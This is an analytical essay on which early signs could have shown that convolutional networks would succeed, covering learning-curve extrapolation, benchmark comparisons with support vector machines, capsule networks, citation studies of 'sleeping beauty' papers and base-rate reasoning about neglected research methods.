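A new method that hasn't been tuned looks worse than it is. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, and the best settings change with the size of the experiment. Viering and Loog warn that tuning once and keeping the same settings distorts the whole learning curve. In Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network, better techniques alone removed more than half of the errors, which gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Gundlach and colleagues admit that their LSTMs might have scaled better with more tuning, because few people have studied how to scale them.

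Tuning also takes most of the compute. The smallest version of the ArchSpace test borrows an existing design's settings for the new one and needs only five training runs. These take about 1.4×10^20 operations, around 1% of what Gundlach and colleagues give as the typical training compute for a notable language model in 2023. The most thorough version tries four to six model sizes at each compute budget and, in Wang and colleagues' example, 16 combinations of settings for each size. This takes 64 to 96 times as much compute, or about as much as training that typical 2023 model. Borrowed settings are reasonable when the new design resembles the old one, so the most unusual methods need the test that uses the most compute.

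The eventual error is hard to estimate from only a few points. In *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020) repeatedly fitted a curve to four noisy measurements of an image classifier's error. The estimated eventual error varied widely between fits, although the estimated error within the measured range was stable. They recommend comparing methods by their error at a chosen data size and the steepness of the curve there. If two methods have similar errors at that size, the one with the steeper curve should do better with more data.

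The 1993 method partly avoided this problem because the training error provided a second measurement at each size. That works less well now because many modern networks fit their training examples almost perfectly, so the training error stays near zero and no longer mirrors the test error.

Curves can also bend, following one exponent over part of their range and another later on, as *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) notes. A survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), describes formulas for such broken curves, but a researcher who has only a few points from before the bend cannot predict it. Performance can even get worse with more data. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, one variety of support vector machine had an irregular curve on 65% of 72 datasets, compared with 4% to 11% for three others. Standardising the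 input data first reduced the 65% to 47%, so some of the irregularity came from how the researchers prepared the data.

The formula itself may be wrong. In one study that Viering and Loog review, at least one of the usual formulas fitted 86 of 121 learning curves for decision trees well. An exponential fitted best in 64 of these, and a power law like the Bell Labs formula in 13. An exponential levels off much sooner than a power law, so two formulas that agree on small training sets can give very different forecasts for large ones.

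Stopping a training run early can reverse the result. In Wang and colleagues' longer test, models with low learning rates had lower loss for most of the training, but one with a higher rate ended with a lower loss. Loss may also be the wrong thing to measure. The settings with the lowest loss did not score highest on practical tasks, and Tay and colleagues found designs that did well on loss but poorly on such tasks.

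The further a projection reaches, the more a small error in the exponent matters. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the improvements they studied together made training 3,360 times as efficient as training an LSTM at 2023 compute budgets, which were far larger than those in their own experiments. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the result at a small budget fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

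Kaplan and colleagues ran into similar trouble when they used results from their smaller models to recommend putting most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Later researchers found that model size and data should grow equally, and traced the mistake partly to the small size of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the old advice at 2023 compute budgets would take 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same performance.

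Wang and colleagues checked their projections at up to about ten times the largest compute budget in the fit. AlexNet needed about seven million times as much computation as the zip-code network of 1989. Projecting that far from a curve measured in 1989 would have meant extrapolating over a much wider range, where a small error in the exponent could have made the forecast very inaccurate.

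## Checking the other early signs

Funders in the 1990s who distrusted such long projections could have checked six simpler signs: a high benchmark rank, success in paid use, transfer to new tasks with little redesign, bigger gains on harder data, backing from theory, and confident experts. To be useful, a sign had to appear well before 2012, distinguish convolutional networks from their rivals, and cost much less to check than the method would cost to fund.

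### A near-tie on handwritten digits

Benchmark rank was the easiest sign to check, because anyone could look it up in a paper. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) compared the Bell Labs classifiers on MNIST, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. A support vector machine and LeNet-4, a convolutional network with about 17,000 parameters, each misread 1.1% of the test digits, while the larger LeNet-5 misread 0.9%. On a test of this size, luck can easily shift an error rate near 1% by 0.1 points, so LeNet-5's lead of 0.2 points was weak evidence. LeNet-5 had also trained on distorted copies of the digits, unlike the support vector machine.

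Supporters of the rival method, support vector machines, soon found a similar trick. Burges and Schölkopf (1996), in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, trained a machine, made altered copies of its support vectors and trained a second machine on the enlarged set. This cut the error from 1.4% to 1.0%, and by 1998 the two methods were equally accurate.

| Year | Best single convolutional network | Best support vector machine |
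|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1998 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 2002–2003 | 0.4% | 0.56% |

The 0.4% error rate comes from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt. They made new training digits by moving every pixel in a random direction, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels moved together, to imitate the wobble of a writer's hand. With simpler distortions, such as rotating and skewing, their convolutional network's error was 0.6%, about the same as the support vector machine's. The wobble-like distortions also helped a fully connected network, which reached 0.7%. So the convolutional network's lead in 2003 owed at least as much to better training data as to convolution.

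Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, checked whether the network's lead over the support vector machine was real. The network had made 14 fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. When Keysers randomly resampled the test set many times, the network came out ahead in 96% of the samples. It beat a much simpler program, which looked for the most similar stored digits while allowing for small local shifts, in 92%. Keysers also listed a support vector machine from Hitachi that used special preprocessing and had the same error rate as the network, 0.42%.

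Keysers concluded that the choice of classifier mattered less than how a program dealt with variation in the images. That was a fair reading of the digit results. People misread about 0.2% of the digits, and a few are ambiguous to anyone, so the best programs had little room to differ. But Keysers did notice that the network had a slight advantage, because it trained in many passes and could use newly distorted digits in each, about 1,000 versions of every original.

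The 1995 comparison contained a better clue in its figures for speed and memory, rather than accuracy. On a workstation, LeNet-5 took 0.04 seconds to read a digit and used 0.24 megabytes of memory. The support vector machine needed 2 seconds and 11 megabytes, because it compared each new digit with about 25,000 stored ones. LeCun and colleagues expected the networks' advantage in speed and memory to grow as training databases grew.

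Other results in the same comparison favoured the support vector machine. It trained in 10 days, compared with 20 for LeNet-5. It was also a new technique and had no built-in knowledge of images, so it would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way. A careful reader in 1995 might have concluded that the support vector machine had more room to improve, and would have been right for the next three years.

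### How the choice of benchmark changes the ranking

A method's rank also depends on which tests its field happens to use. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed this in *The Benchmark Lottery* by averaging the scores of more than 55 language models over different selections of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

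The result is less alarming than it sounds. Only six of the 55 models ever came first, so even a half-sized benchmark ruled out most of the field. Many of the models were also transformer variants, and small differences between similar models are easy to reverse. But the leading digit classifiers were about as close to one another, so their order was just as unreliable.

A method can also score well on a benchmark without having the skill the benchmark is meant to test. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) recall that fish were easy to detect in Caltech 101 because no other objects had water behind them. They also cite comparisons in which methods that did well on some datasets often failed on others.

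In 2004, a funder's impression of convolutional networks would have depended on the dataset. On MNIST, they performed about as well as support vector machines. Caltech 101 had too few images to train a large network. On NORB, a dataset of toy photographs, convolutional networks had a clear lead.

### A wider gap on harder images

LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, built NORB from photographs of 50 toys: animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They painted every toy the same green and made the pictures grey, so that programs could identify the toys only by shape. Two cameras took 1,944 pairs of pictures of each toy, covering 36 directions, 9 heights and 6 kinds of lighting. The programs trained on half of the toys and then classified the other half.

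| Test | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain background, toy centred | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Plain background, toy shifted, tilted and resized | too large to train | 7.1% |
| Textured background | too large to train | 10.6% |
| Cluttered background, two cameras | too large to train | 16.7% |
| Cluttered background, one camera | too large to train | 39.9% |

The gap was much wider than on digits. The support vector machine made almost twice as many errors as the network, compared with about 1.3 times as many on MNIST in 2003. The network's lead grew from 0.14 percentage points to 6.

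The support vector machine also had trouble with large problems, as the 1995 comparison had hinted. It failed to reach a solution in several days on the full-sized pairs of pictures, and the 12.6% result came from shrunken pictures taken by one camera. Its training calculation grows with the square of the number of examples, so it was 144 times as large for the textured and cluttered sets, which had 12 times as many examples as the plain one. When LeCun and colleagues tested a machine trained on centred toys with pictures of shifted ones, it got at least 34% wrong.

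The comparison wasn't quite even, because the network received full-sized pictures from both cameras. But a support vector machine given 95 summary numbers calculated from both full-sized pictures still had a 13.3% error rate, so the shrinking and the missing camera probably don't explain most of the gap.

More seriously, the experiment left out the strongest rival, a support vector machine with hand-designed features, the kind then winning in object recognition. LeCun and colleagues gave their support vector machines only pixels or a statistical summary of pixels, so NORB showed only that convolutional networks beat machines given those inputs. Designed features also solve much of the size problem, because they allow a simpler, linear machine that doesn't compare each image with thousands of stored ones. Such machines later handled the 1.2 million images of the ImageNet contest.

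The last row of the table would also have worried a sceptic. With a single camera and cluttered backgrounds, as in ordinary photographs, the network got two in five images wrong. Guessing would have got five in six wrong, so the network had learned something, but it was far from a usable product.

Even with these doubts, NORB was the best sign available in the first half of the 2000s. It appeared at CVPR, the vision researchers' own conference, eight years before AlexNet. Following it up would also have taken little computing time. Training the network took about 250,000 steps, each needing some 12 million multiplications if the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. At 100 million multiplications a second, a modest speed for 2004, training would have taken about eight hours. A funder could have paid a student to try the field's favourite hand-designed features on the same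 pictures. If the network had still been well ahead, the case for supporting it would have been much stronger.

### Transfer to new tasks

If a method works on several unrelated tasks, its success on the first probably wasn't a fluke. Convolutional networks looked promising early by this measure. By 1998 researchers had used them to read handwritten and printed characters and to recognise faces. They had also used versions that slide their filters along time, instead of across an image, to recognise speech sounds and spoken words and to verify signatures.

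But the rival methods also worked on new tasks. Face detection was the most obvious test outside reading, and LeCun and colleagues cite a 1994 detector that used a convolutional network, a 1997 detector that used support vector machines, and a 2001 detector that used many very simple features. All three were successful, so a funder who used faces as the test would have learned that face detection was tractable, but little about which method to back. Support vector machines were spreading even further. In 1996 Burges and Schölkopf noted that people were using them to predict numerical quantities and solve difficult equations, as well as to recognise patterns.

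Convolutional networks stood out because they took little work to adapt to a new task, so counting tasks was the wrong test. To move a support vector machine from digits to faces, someone usually had to think of suitable features. The network for NORB alternated filtering and averaging layers, as the digit-reading networks had, and learned new filters from pictures of the toys. The main changes were larger inputs, more feature maps and a first layer that took in two pictures instead of one. A funder could have asked how many weeks of expert work each new task had taken, but papers seldom reported this.

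LeCun's scene-labelling network passed a much harder test without designed features. According to *Learning hierarchical features for scene labeling* (2013), the journal version of that work, the network learned from raw pixels and examined regions of several sizes around each point, so it could use both the texture at a spot and the wider scene. A separate procedure then divided the picture into regions and tidied up the labels, so this wasn't a pure transfer.

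*Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* was probably the strongest single result before AlexNet, but it came too late to give anyone much of a head start. LeCun's group first posted it in February 2012, about eight months before AlexNet's win became public.

It would also have been a mistake to insist on no redesign at all, because convolutional networks would have failed that test even after they had taken over the field. Yuille and Liu describe how, after 2012, deep networks brought large improvements in detecting edges, locating people's joints, estimating depth and many other visual tasks. But researchers usually designed a separate network for each task, and a network built for one was seldom well suited to another.

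### What paying customers could tell a funder

The banks' cheque readers were visible from 1996, and checking on them would have taken a few phone calls. They were more reliable evidence than a benchmark in one respect, because a bank loses money when a machine misreads a cheque. They also had to decide where one character ends and the next begins, and to reject scraps of ink that aren't characters, neither of which MNIST tested. LeCun and colleagues thought a big advantage of neural networks was that they could learn to reject such scraps while learning to read.

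Speed mattered to customers as well. At the rates measured in 1995, reading ten digits would have taken LeNet-5 less than half a second and the support vector machine 20 seconds. So paid use did distinguish the two methods, but it mainly reflected their speed. The lack of products based on support vector machines was weak evidence against the method in 1996, when it was only a few years old.

Reading cheques is a narrow task, however. Cheques have a known layout and dark writing on light paper, and a clerk can deal with the difficult ones. A funder who knew that the cheque reader worked would have had good reason to support other kinds of document reading, but little reason to expect success with photographs of dogs. The cheque reader did not persuade other engineers either. In 2003 Simard and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks had never become popular with engineers, and blamed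 the difficulty of programming them.

### Why theory warned against large networks

The statistical theory of the time favoured support vector machines. *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) contrasted two ways to choose a classifier. One is to pick whichever makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. But a very flexible classifier can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so a low training error proves little. The other is to also limit the classifier's capacity, allowing more only when there are enough examples to justify it.

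Theorists made this precise by defining capacity, h, as the largest number of points that a classifier could label in every possible way. A straight line in a plane can separate three points (not in a row) into any two groups, but no four points, so its capacity is three. For problems with two classes, one standard result limits the gap between the error on new examples and the error on P training examples:

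```
gap ≤ √[ ( h × (ln(2P/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ) ) / P ]
```

The limit holds with probability 1 − δ, whatever the data look like. With MNIST's 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, it gives these values:

| Capacity h | Largest gap the theory allows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 12 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 31 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 76 percentage points |
| 60,000 | 130 percentage points |

Nobody knew the capacity of LeNet-5, but researchers often used the number of parameters as a rough substitute, and LeNet-5 had about 60,000. Using that number as the capacity gives a limit of 130 percentage points on the gap between training and test error, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 100%. When LeNet-5 trained on the undistorted digits, its error was 0.35% on the training set and 0.95% on the test set, a gap of 0.6 points.

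The mathematics was correct, but people concluded too much from it. The formula gives an upper limit for the worst possible data, and real images are far from that case. A high limit means the theory can't guarantee good results, but it doesn't predict bad ones.

Counting parameters was also a poor way to measure capacity, as support vector machines showed. A support vector machine can work implicitly with all the products of up to four pixels from a 20 by 20 picture, which come to about a billion features. That many features should have made it fail if a simple count were a good measure, but Vapnik's theory explained that a wide margin between the classes keeps the effective capacity low. Theorists had no comparable reason to trust a neural network with 60,000 weights.

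By 1995 there was also evidence that networks had less effective capacity than their size suggested. One of the fully connected networks in the Bell Labs comparison had about 123,300 weights, two for every training digit, yet it misread only 1.6% of the test digits. LeCun and colleagues, who included Vapnik, called this "somewhat of a mystery". They conjectured that training itself limits the network's capacity, because the weights start small, which makes the network behave almost like a simple linear classifier, and capacity grows only as training enlarges them. They asked for better theory and more experiments.

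The theory was right that large networks risk overfitting. AlexNet had about 50 parameters for every training image and relied on dropout to avoid fitting those images too closely. But the risk became serious much later than the theory predicted, and the warning led researchers to favour small networks when recognising photographs needed a very large one.

The theory did correctly favour convolutional networks over fully connected ones, because weight sharing reduces capacity. That could have helped a funder choose between two kinds of neural network, but the same theory would have led them to choose support vector machines over neural networks, which was the wrong choice.

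### The 1995 bet

In 1995, Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik bet on how much this missing theory mattered. Jackel expected a theory of big networks by 2000. Vapnik bet against that, but added that he should still win if he found the explanation himself. He also expected that nobody would be using big networks by 2005.

Vapnik was right that no such theory would arrive by 2000, so Jackel lost his half of the bet. But Vapnik also expected the networks to disappear without a theory, and he lost his half because people were still using them in 2005. Simard's group had set the MNIST record with one in 2003, and the NORB results had come out in 2004.

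The bet is unusually good evidence about expert opinion. Both men knew the subject as well as anyone, worked in the same laboratory and had co-written a comparison of classifiers. They still expected opposite things, and the forecast each proposed was wrong. Anyone relying on expert conviction would have had to choose between them, and their knowledge of the field gave no basis for choosing.

LeCun was the most persistent believer. In *Invariant Recognition*, the slides for a 2005 talk, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues called methods that compare whole images with stored templates "doomed" because the number of templates grows exponentially with the number of ways an object's appearance can vary. In the NORB dataset, variations in viewing direction, height and lighting already gave 1,944 views of each toy. Adding ten horizontal positions, ten vertical positions and ten sizes would bring the total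 to almost two million.

This argument was more useful than LeCun's confidence because other people could check it. It explains why the support vector machine struggled when the toys moved, and it identifies the kind of method that should fail. But it gave no reason to expect convolutional networks to beat designed features that describe small patches of an image, since those features don't need a template for every view either.

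Conviction alone would have been a poor guide to which of LeCun's own ideas would work. He had been just as sure that deep networks needed to learn from unlabelled data first, but AlexNet worked without that step.

### Ranking the signs

The ranking below depends mainly on whether a sign would have helped someone choose convolutional networks over support vector machines for recognising photographs. A judgement rests on hindsight if an observer would have needed to know what happened in 2012 to reach it.

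| Rank | Sign | When people could see it | Did it separate the methods? | Cost of checking | Does the judgement rest on hindsight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gains on harder data | 2004 | Yes, though nobody had included designed features in the comparison | Hours of computing and some weeks of a student's time | Partly. The wider gap was plain in 2004, but not that it would extend to photographs and designed features |
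| 2 | Transfer with little redesign | 1994 for faces, 2004 for toys, 2012 for scenes | Weakly before 2012, because rivals also found faces | Months of work for each new task | Mostly. Support vector machines also looked versatile in the 1990s |
| 3 | Success in paid use | 1996 | On speed and cost, but only for reading documents | A few phone calls | No. Anyone could see that cheques were a narrow task |
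| 4 | Benchmark rank | 1995 to 2003 | Hardly, since the methods were level in 1998 and close in 2003 | An hour of reading | No. The role of chance was easy to calculate at the time |
| 5 | Expert conviction | 1995 | No, because leading experts disagreed | A few conversations | No for the disagreement. Yes for any claim that LeCun was the one to follow |
| 6 | Backing from theory | 1991 | Yes, but it favoured the wrong method | A few days with a specialist | Partly. The 1995 results already cast doubt on the warning, but nobody had tested it on very large networks |

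## Allowing for neglected methods that never succeed

People study the early history of convolutional networks because the networks succeeded. A funder in the 1990s would also have seen methods that had keen supporters and promising results but never succeeded. The funder couldn't tell in advance which methods would succeed.

One success can show that an early sign was present, but not how often failed methods showed the same sign. If most failed methods also did well on a small benchmark, a good score is weak evidence that a method will succeed. The excuse that computers are still too slow has the same weakness. Liu quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, on why he gave up on large random networks after the 1950s. Minsky decided that either the idea was bad or it needed thousands or millions of neurons, which he couldn't afford. A small network would have disappointed him in either case,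 so its results couldn't show which explanation was right.

People who argue for patience usually cite successes. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, argue that judging research by benchmarks kills ideas before their value shows. They concede that nobody can observe the lost ideas, and they use an analogy from conservation to answer the objection that all their examples eventually succeeded. Nobody knows which lost species would have proved essential, yet most people accept the case for protecting many species. This is a fair argument for funding a variety of work, but it doesn't help a funder judge a particular method.

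### Building a comparison group

A fair comparison starts from a list of methods that someone draws up without looking at what became of them:

1. Choose a date and a source of candidates, such as every method presented at a certain conference in 1995.
2. Keep the methods that had committed advocates, an early result and a claim that faster computers would bring more.
3. Using only documents from that time, write down which early signs each method showed.
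4. Define success, then check every method after the same number of years.

The third step limits hindsight bias, because people who know that a method succeeded may remember its early results as more convincing than they were. The number of years in the fourth step can change the answer. For example, someone who checked convolutional networks in 1998, nine years after the zip-code network, would have recorded a failure in general object recognition.

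Even a full set of conference proceedings leaves out many failures. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for 24,900 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2025, and found that 71.2% never reappeared in any indexed venue or as a preprint. The true share may be lower, because Huang matched papers by title and authors sometimes change titles. But anyone working only from published papers will still overestimate how often ideas succeed.

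### Capsule networks

Capsule networks belong in the comparison group because they had a famous advocate and good early results, and their lack of success could be blamed on hardware. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced the best-known version. An ordinary unit outputs a single number, while a capsule outputs a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction describes properties such as position and tilt. Each capsule predicts the outputs of the capsules in the next layer and sends more of its signal to those whose outputs match its prediction. Hinton and his co-authors hoped this would let the network identify which parts belong to which object.

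| Test | Error of convolutional network | Error of capsule network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.39% | 0.25% |
| Two overlapping digits | 8.1% | 5.2% |
| Digits distorted in ways not seen in training | 34% | 21% |

In the first test, the capsule network also had less than a quarter as many parameters as its rival. But all three tests used MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, the submitted paper reported an error of 15.7%, which a NeurIPS reviewer called similar to that of early convolutional networks. Cireşan's group had reached 11.21% five years earlier by averaging several networks. So the capsule network's advantage disappeared on harder images, whereas convolutional networks' lead had grown when LeCun's group moved from digits to toys.

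Sabour and her co-authors compared capsules with the recurrent networks used for speech recognition in the early 2000s, which they considered a better approach that still needed many small insights. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) found that the easiest and fastest way to run convolutional capsules in standard software moved about a hundred times as much data as necessary. A researcher could reasonably have blamed a disappointing result on the available hardware and software.

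Later experiments pointed to two faults in the method itself that faster chips would not have cured. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that the best capsule variant classified 60.07% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers. They trained 121 versions of the 2017 design to find out why. In one set of networks with 16 capsules per hidden layer, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training, because the gradients had shrunk too much as they passed back through the layers. In the middle layers, capsules sent their signals to almost the same targets whatever the picture showed, so the networks hadn't learned how parts make up objects.

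This diagnosis covers one design, and another version of the idea might still work. Sahu and Altahhan (2024), in *Mitigating Vanishing Activations in Deep CapsNets Using Channel Pruning*, were still trying to reduce the number of inactive capsules. Others have found small uses for the method, such as assessing mortgage risk (*Capsule Network-Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources*, 2025). Nine years after the 2017 paper, capsules have not replaced the standard methods in image recognition.

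### Other failures and late successes

Hierarchical temporal memory has had longer to succeed. Jeff Hawkins, the creator of the Palm handheld computer, based it on his theory of how the neocortex works and co-founded Numenta in 2005 to develop it. Numenta's chief executive, Donna Dubinsky, said commercial products might take several years, according to Internet News' *Palm/Handspring Creators Venture Into The Brain*. Twenty years later, Numenta turned its research on a successor theory into a nonprofit with seven full-time employees under an executive director. The wider field has not adopted the method. It fits the comparison group less well than capsules do, because at the launch Numenta's founders asked for time, not specifically for faster computers.

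Layer-by-layer pretraining, which Hinton, LeCun and Bengio promoted from 2006, is harder to classify. A researcher trained the first layer on unlabelled images until it captured common patterns, then trained each later layer on the output of the one before. Backpropagation with labelled images came last. The technique helped to revive interest in neural networks, but researchers largely abandoned it after AlexNet succeeded without it. But the broader idea of starting with unlabelled data became the normal way to build language models, although developers train all the layers of these models together. An assessor could therefore record either a failure or a success, depending on how narrowly they define the method.

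Other methods besides convolutional networks also succeeded late. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, in 1997. Lotfi and colleagues recount that it gathered citations slowly for a decade and later powered voice assistants. Neural machine translation also dates from 1997, but statistical translation dominated until neural systems became competitive in 2014.

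All three methods were neural networks and benefited from the same improvements in chips, data and training techniques, so their successes aren't three separate pieces of evidence that persisting with a neglected method works. If GPUs had stayed hard to program, all three might have taken longer to succeed. Nobody can work out a success rate for neglected methods from the handful described here, because these are all well known and most neglected methods are not.

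### How often neglected papers wake up

Studies of delayed recognition cover far more cases, but they count papers rather than methods. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) gave the name "sleeping beauty" to a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. Van Raan wanted to answer researchers who defended their little-cited papers as ahead of their time. He called this defense the Mendel syndrome, after Gregor Mendel, whose work on plant genetics waited 34 years for recognition.

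Van Raan measured how long a paper slept, how few citations it received in that time, and how many it received in the four years after. Of about a million papers from 1988, 41 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received 21 to 30 in the next four. Only seven others woke more strongly from such a deep sleep. His counts for different periods roughly followed this formula:

```
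number of sleeping beauties ∝ s^−2.7 × c_s^2.5 × c_w^−6.6
```

Here s is the length of the sleep, c_s is the citations during the sleep, and c_w is the citations after waking. With the other two quantities fixed, doubling the sleep from five to ten years divides the number of sleeping beauties by about 6.5, and doubling the citations after waking divides it by about 97. So a long wait isn't evidence that recognition is close.

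A funder needs to know the chance that a paper already neglected for years will later attract attention. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan found 989,205 physics papers that had gone five years without a citation. Only 52 of them, or one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. In *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), van Raan and Winnink put the chance at about one in a thousand for papers with few or no citations in their first five years.

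Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that such results depend on arbitrary thresholds. They proposed a "beauty coefficient", B, that needs none. It compares a paper's citations with a straight line from its first year to its peak year:

```
line(t) = c_0 + (c_peak − c_0) × t / t_peak
B = sum of [line(t) − c_t] / max(1, c_t), from t = 0 to t_peak
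```

Here c_t is the number of citations at age t, and t_peak is the age at which the paper receives the most. An invented paper that peaks after five years shows the arithmetic:

| Age in years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Straight line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Contribution to B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The contributions add up to B = 13. A paper whose citations rose steadily along the line would score 0. The awakening year is the year when the paper's citations are furthest from the line, here at age four. A longer period with few citations or a higher peak raises B.

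Ke and his co-authors calculated B for 22.4 million papers from the Web of Science database and for 384,649 physics papers, all with at least one citation. Most papers scored low, but the scores were continuous, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. They concluded that delayed recognition is far from exceptional. This conflicts with van Raan's result less than it seems, because he had also described a continuous range, and the number of sleeping beauties depends on the chosen cutoff. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data with many variables, had one of the highest scores, 3,978, and its citations took off only in 2002.

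Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, warned that a paper might wake by chance, without anyone rediscovering its importance. Ke and colleagues tested a version of this by randomly reshuffling citations among physics papers. The highest B they got was 30, while one real paper scored 1,722. Chance may therefore account for mild cases but not extreme ones.

*Sleeping beauties in Computer Science* (Dey, Roy and colleagues, 2017) defines a sleeping beauty as a paper whose yearly citations stayed below 20% of their eventual peak for its first ten years. It found 5,086 in computer science, including 0.23% of all papers in machine learning and pattern recognition. Two other published definitions gave 38,570 and 169,209 on the same data. The researchers also trained a classifier to spot future sleeping beauties soon after publication. About 73% of the papers it picked were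 sleeping beauties, and it found 45% of all the sleeping beauties. But the study included only papers that eventually reached 20 citations, so these results are little evidence that the classifier could tell a future sleeping beauty from a paper that nobody will ever cite.

*Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) has a similar limitation, because its ranking covers only the 300 papers with the highest yearly citation peaks. It identifies the 1996 lasso paper as a sleeping beauty, and the lasso is now a standard method for choosing which variables to use in a statistical model.

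### Why citations give no base rate for methods

A funder can't treat one in a thousand as the base rate of success for neglected methods, because a method's history usually spans many papers. Researchers kept publishing on convolutional networks while they were neglected, so the method could be out of favour even if each paper on it was still being cited.

Citations also measure attention rather than practical success. The 2017 capsule paper prompted so much follow-up work that it would count as an immediate success by citations. Citations can also understate an idea's influence. Physics World's *‘Hidden’ citations conceal the true impact of scientific research* (2024) reports that researchers often stop citing the source of an idea once it becomes common knowledge.

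The most serious problem is that the studies include many papers that contain no new method. Van Raan told Pesquisa FAPESP that the great majority of unnoticed articles stay unnoticed because they are not interesting. A method with committed advocates and a good early result should have a better chance than one in a thousand, but these studies can't show how much better.

### From a base rate to a forecast

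The assessor therefore has to assume a base rate and see how much the answer depends on it. Suppose that 5 of 100 neglected methods will succeed, and that an early sign appears in 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures.

| | Will succeed | Will fail | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Methods with one sign | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| Methods with two independent signs | 3.2 | 3.8 | 46% |

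The sign is four times as common among successes as among failures, but 19 of the 23 methods that show it fail because failures far outnumber successes overall. A method without the sign has only a 1 in 77 chance of succeeding. Requiring a second sign of the same strength would keep 80% of the four successes and 20% of the 19 failures.

The same calculation works in odds. The starting odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each independent sign multiplies them by 80/20 = 4, which gives 4 to 19 and then 16 to 19. The assumed base rate makes a large difference:

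| Base rate | Chance after one sign | Chance after two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |

The strength of the sign is also uncertain, and an assessor can learn how often it misleads only from failed methods. Suppose the sign appears in 4 of 20 failures, or 20%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. With a 5% base rate, the chance of success after one sign could then be anywhere from about 9% to 40%.

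Many real signs are much weaker than the invented one. *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (2022) found that the most interdisciplinary tenth of papers from the 1970s were 25% more likely to become sleeping beauties than the least interdisciplinary tenth. A difference of that size would raise a 5% chance to only about 6%.

Rejection by reviewers seems to be even less informative. Huang compared review scores at ICLR with a measure of how far a paper redirected later research, and found almost no correlation. Rejected papers that remained in the citation record scored about as high on this measure as accepted ones. The measure uses only citations between ICLR submissions and ranks some important follow-up papers low, so it may miss real differences. Still, these figures don't support advocates who present a rejection as a sign of originality.

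### Why signs seldom add up

Multiplying the odds twice is correct only if the two signs are independent among the successes and among the failures. Among the failures, methods that show the first sign must be no more likely than the others to show the second. But a skilled laboratory can often get a second good result on a similar task even with a method that ultimately fails.

Suppose the second sign appears in 90% of the successes and 60% of the failures among methods that already show the first. That leaves 3.6 successes and 11.4 failures, so having both signs raises the chance of success to 24%, not 46%. If the second sign always accompanies the first, the chance stays at 17%.

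The capsule network's lower errors on plain, overlapping and distorted digits are closer to one sign than three, because one group obtained all three results with digits from the same collection. The early evidence for convolutional networks had much the same weakness, since the MNIST scores and the cheque reader both came from Bell Labs and both involved reading characters. The NORB result added more because it used photographs of objects, although LeCun led that work too. A test on different data by a laboratory with no stake in the method would come closer to a second independent sign.

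## Judging methods that are neglected now

Nobody knows in 2026 which neglected methods will succeed, so an assessor has to work from the kind of incomplete evidence that was available in the 1990s. The history of convolutional networks suggests six questions to ask about a candidate:

1. How neglected is it, counting papers, money, software and compute separately?
2. What is the largest scale anyone has tried?
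3. How does its error fall with scale, compared with a rival that someone has tuned equally well?
4. Which complement is missing, and when will it arrive?
5. Does it suit current chips?
6. What result would count against it?

The method's advocates should answer the last question before the next experiment. Otherwise they can blame any disappointing result on slow computers, as supporters of capsule networks could.

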